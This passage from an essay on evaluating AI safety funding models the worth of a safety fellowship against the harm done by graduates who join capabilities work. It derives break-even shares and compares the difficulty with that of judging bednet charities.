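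The model also compares general alignment research with work on making AI systems care about animals. The animal work helps only if someone solves alignment, which has a 12% chance in the model, and only if aligned AI wouldn't be good for animals anyway. But the author expects the animal work to cost 3 to 30 times less and to attract further money to a neglected field. The model estimates that it is 2.7 times as cost-effective for animals as general alignment research, with a 90% range from 0.34 to 7.9. If the animal work attracts no further money, general alignment research is 1.5 times better for animals. The model counts misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals, although such an AI could end the suffering of wild animals or greatly increase suffering.

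### A ledger for one fellowship

Suppose a funder pays for a fellowship with 100 graduates. Twenty leave AI, and the other 80 work on either safety or capabilities. Let one unit be the average good that a graduate's safety career adds beyond what would have happened without the fellowship. If all 80 work on safety, the fellowship produces 80 units.

The next table lists other effects and scores them the way GiveWell scores effects it hasn't modelled. There are no comparable models of fellowships, so the table omits the score for consistency with other models and makes each remaining point worth 15% instead of 10%. A full score still keeps 90% of the original guess. All the guesses and scores are illustrative.

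| Effect | Guess, in units | Evidence (0–3) | Ease of modelling (0–3) | Units counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates start new safety organisations | +20 | 1 | 1 | +6 |
| Graduates teach and recruit others | +20 | 1 | 2 | +9 |
| Safety findings make models more capable or marketable | −20 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| Graduates start companies that speed up AI | −20 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| The fellowship lends credibility to developers | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
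| Tests cause accidents | −5 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Effects on animals | ? | 0 | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | −20 | | | −3 |

After scoring, the net harm appears to be 3 units instead of 20. Much of the difference comes from lent credibility, which is scored as zero instead of −15 only because nobody knows how to measure it. Joshi found the same problem in GiveWell's sheet.

Now let s be the share of all graduates who work on capabilities. Let h be the harm that each of them does, as a multiple of the good that a safety graduate does. Each one costs the fellowship a unit of safety work and adds h units of harm, so the total is

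80 − 3 − 100 × s × (1 + h)

| Share working on capabilities | h = 0.2 | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 5% | 71 | 67 | 47 | 22 |
| 10% | 65 | 57 | 17 | −33 |
| 20% | 53 | 37 | −43 | −143 |
| 40% | 29 | −3 | −163 | −363 |
| Break-even share | 64% | 39% | 13% | 7% |

The break-even share is 0.77 / (1 + h). Using the raw guesses instead of the scored ones lowers it to 0.60 / (1 + h), or 30% when h is 1. The value of h therefore matters much more than the scores do.

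Suppose a graduate speeds up AI progress by a fraction f over a whole career. Dangerous systems then arrive sooner by that fraction of the career, and every safety researcher loses that much time to prepare. With S safety researchers, the total loss as a share of one safety career is

h = S × f

This assumes that safety and capabilities employers would find the graduate equally hard to replace. If 2,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capabilities, an average capabilities worker has an f of 1/50,000, so h is only 0.04. The fellowship would break even with 74% of its graduates in capabilities. But Christiano guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. An f of 0.3% raises h to 6 and lowers the break-even share to 11%.

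Few graduates will have that much influence. If one in a hundred of those who work on capabilities had it and the rest had average influence, the mean h would be about 0.1 and the break-even share about 70%. That is reassuring, but the formula counts only the time that safety researchers lose. A funder who thinks faster progress also starts races between companies, or gives governments too little time to respond, should use a larger h.

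Some graduates would have worked on capabilities without the fellowship, and the funder shouldn't count their harm against it. If that share is s₀, the break-even share rises to

(0.77 + h × s₀) / (1 + h)

With an h of 10 and an s₀ of 10%, it rises from 7% to 16%. For a funder who thinks capabilities work is extremely harmful, the most important question is whether the fellowship draws people into that work or away from it. A near-miss comparison of applicants would help answer this if the researcher also recorded who took capabilities jobs.

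### Why bednets are easier to judge

Apart from the dispute about animals, almost everyone agrees that preventing a child's death from malaria is good. People who fund or work on AI safety can disagree about whether the main effect of a grant is good or bad. Mechanize's founders would make h negative, since they think faster progress helps people. At the other extreme, someone who thinks alignment research mainly makes AI products easier to sell would count some of the 80 units of safety work as harm.

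The side effects are also larger relative to the intended benefit. GiveWell's largest percentage adjustment for nets in Uganda, before it considers the charity and other funders, is 20%. For the fellowship, the raw guesses for the harmful effects add up to 75% of the intended benefit, without counting any graduates who join capabilities teams.

Evaluators can correct a noisy estimate for bednets by comparing it with results from many similar campaigns. In AI safety, there has been only one grant like OpenAI's and one method like RLHF, so evaluators have little basis for deciding how far to shrink an estimate. Fellowships are an exception, because they run every year and have hundreds of graduates. A funder could require each programme to publish how many of its graduates work on safety, how many work on capabilities, how many work outside AI, and how many it couldn't trace.
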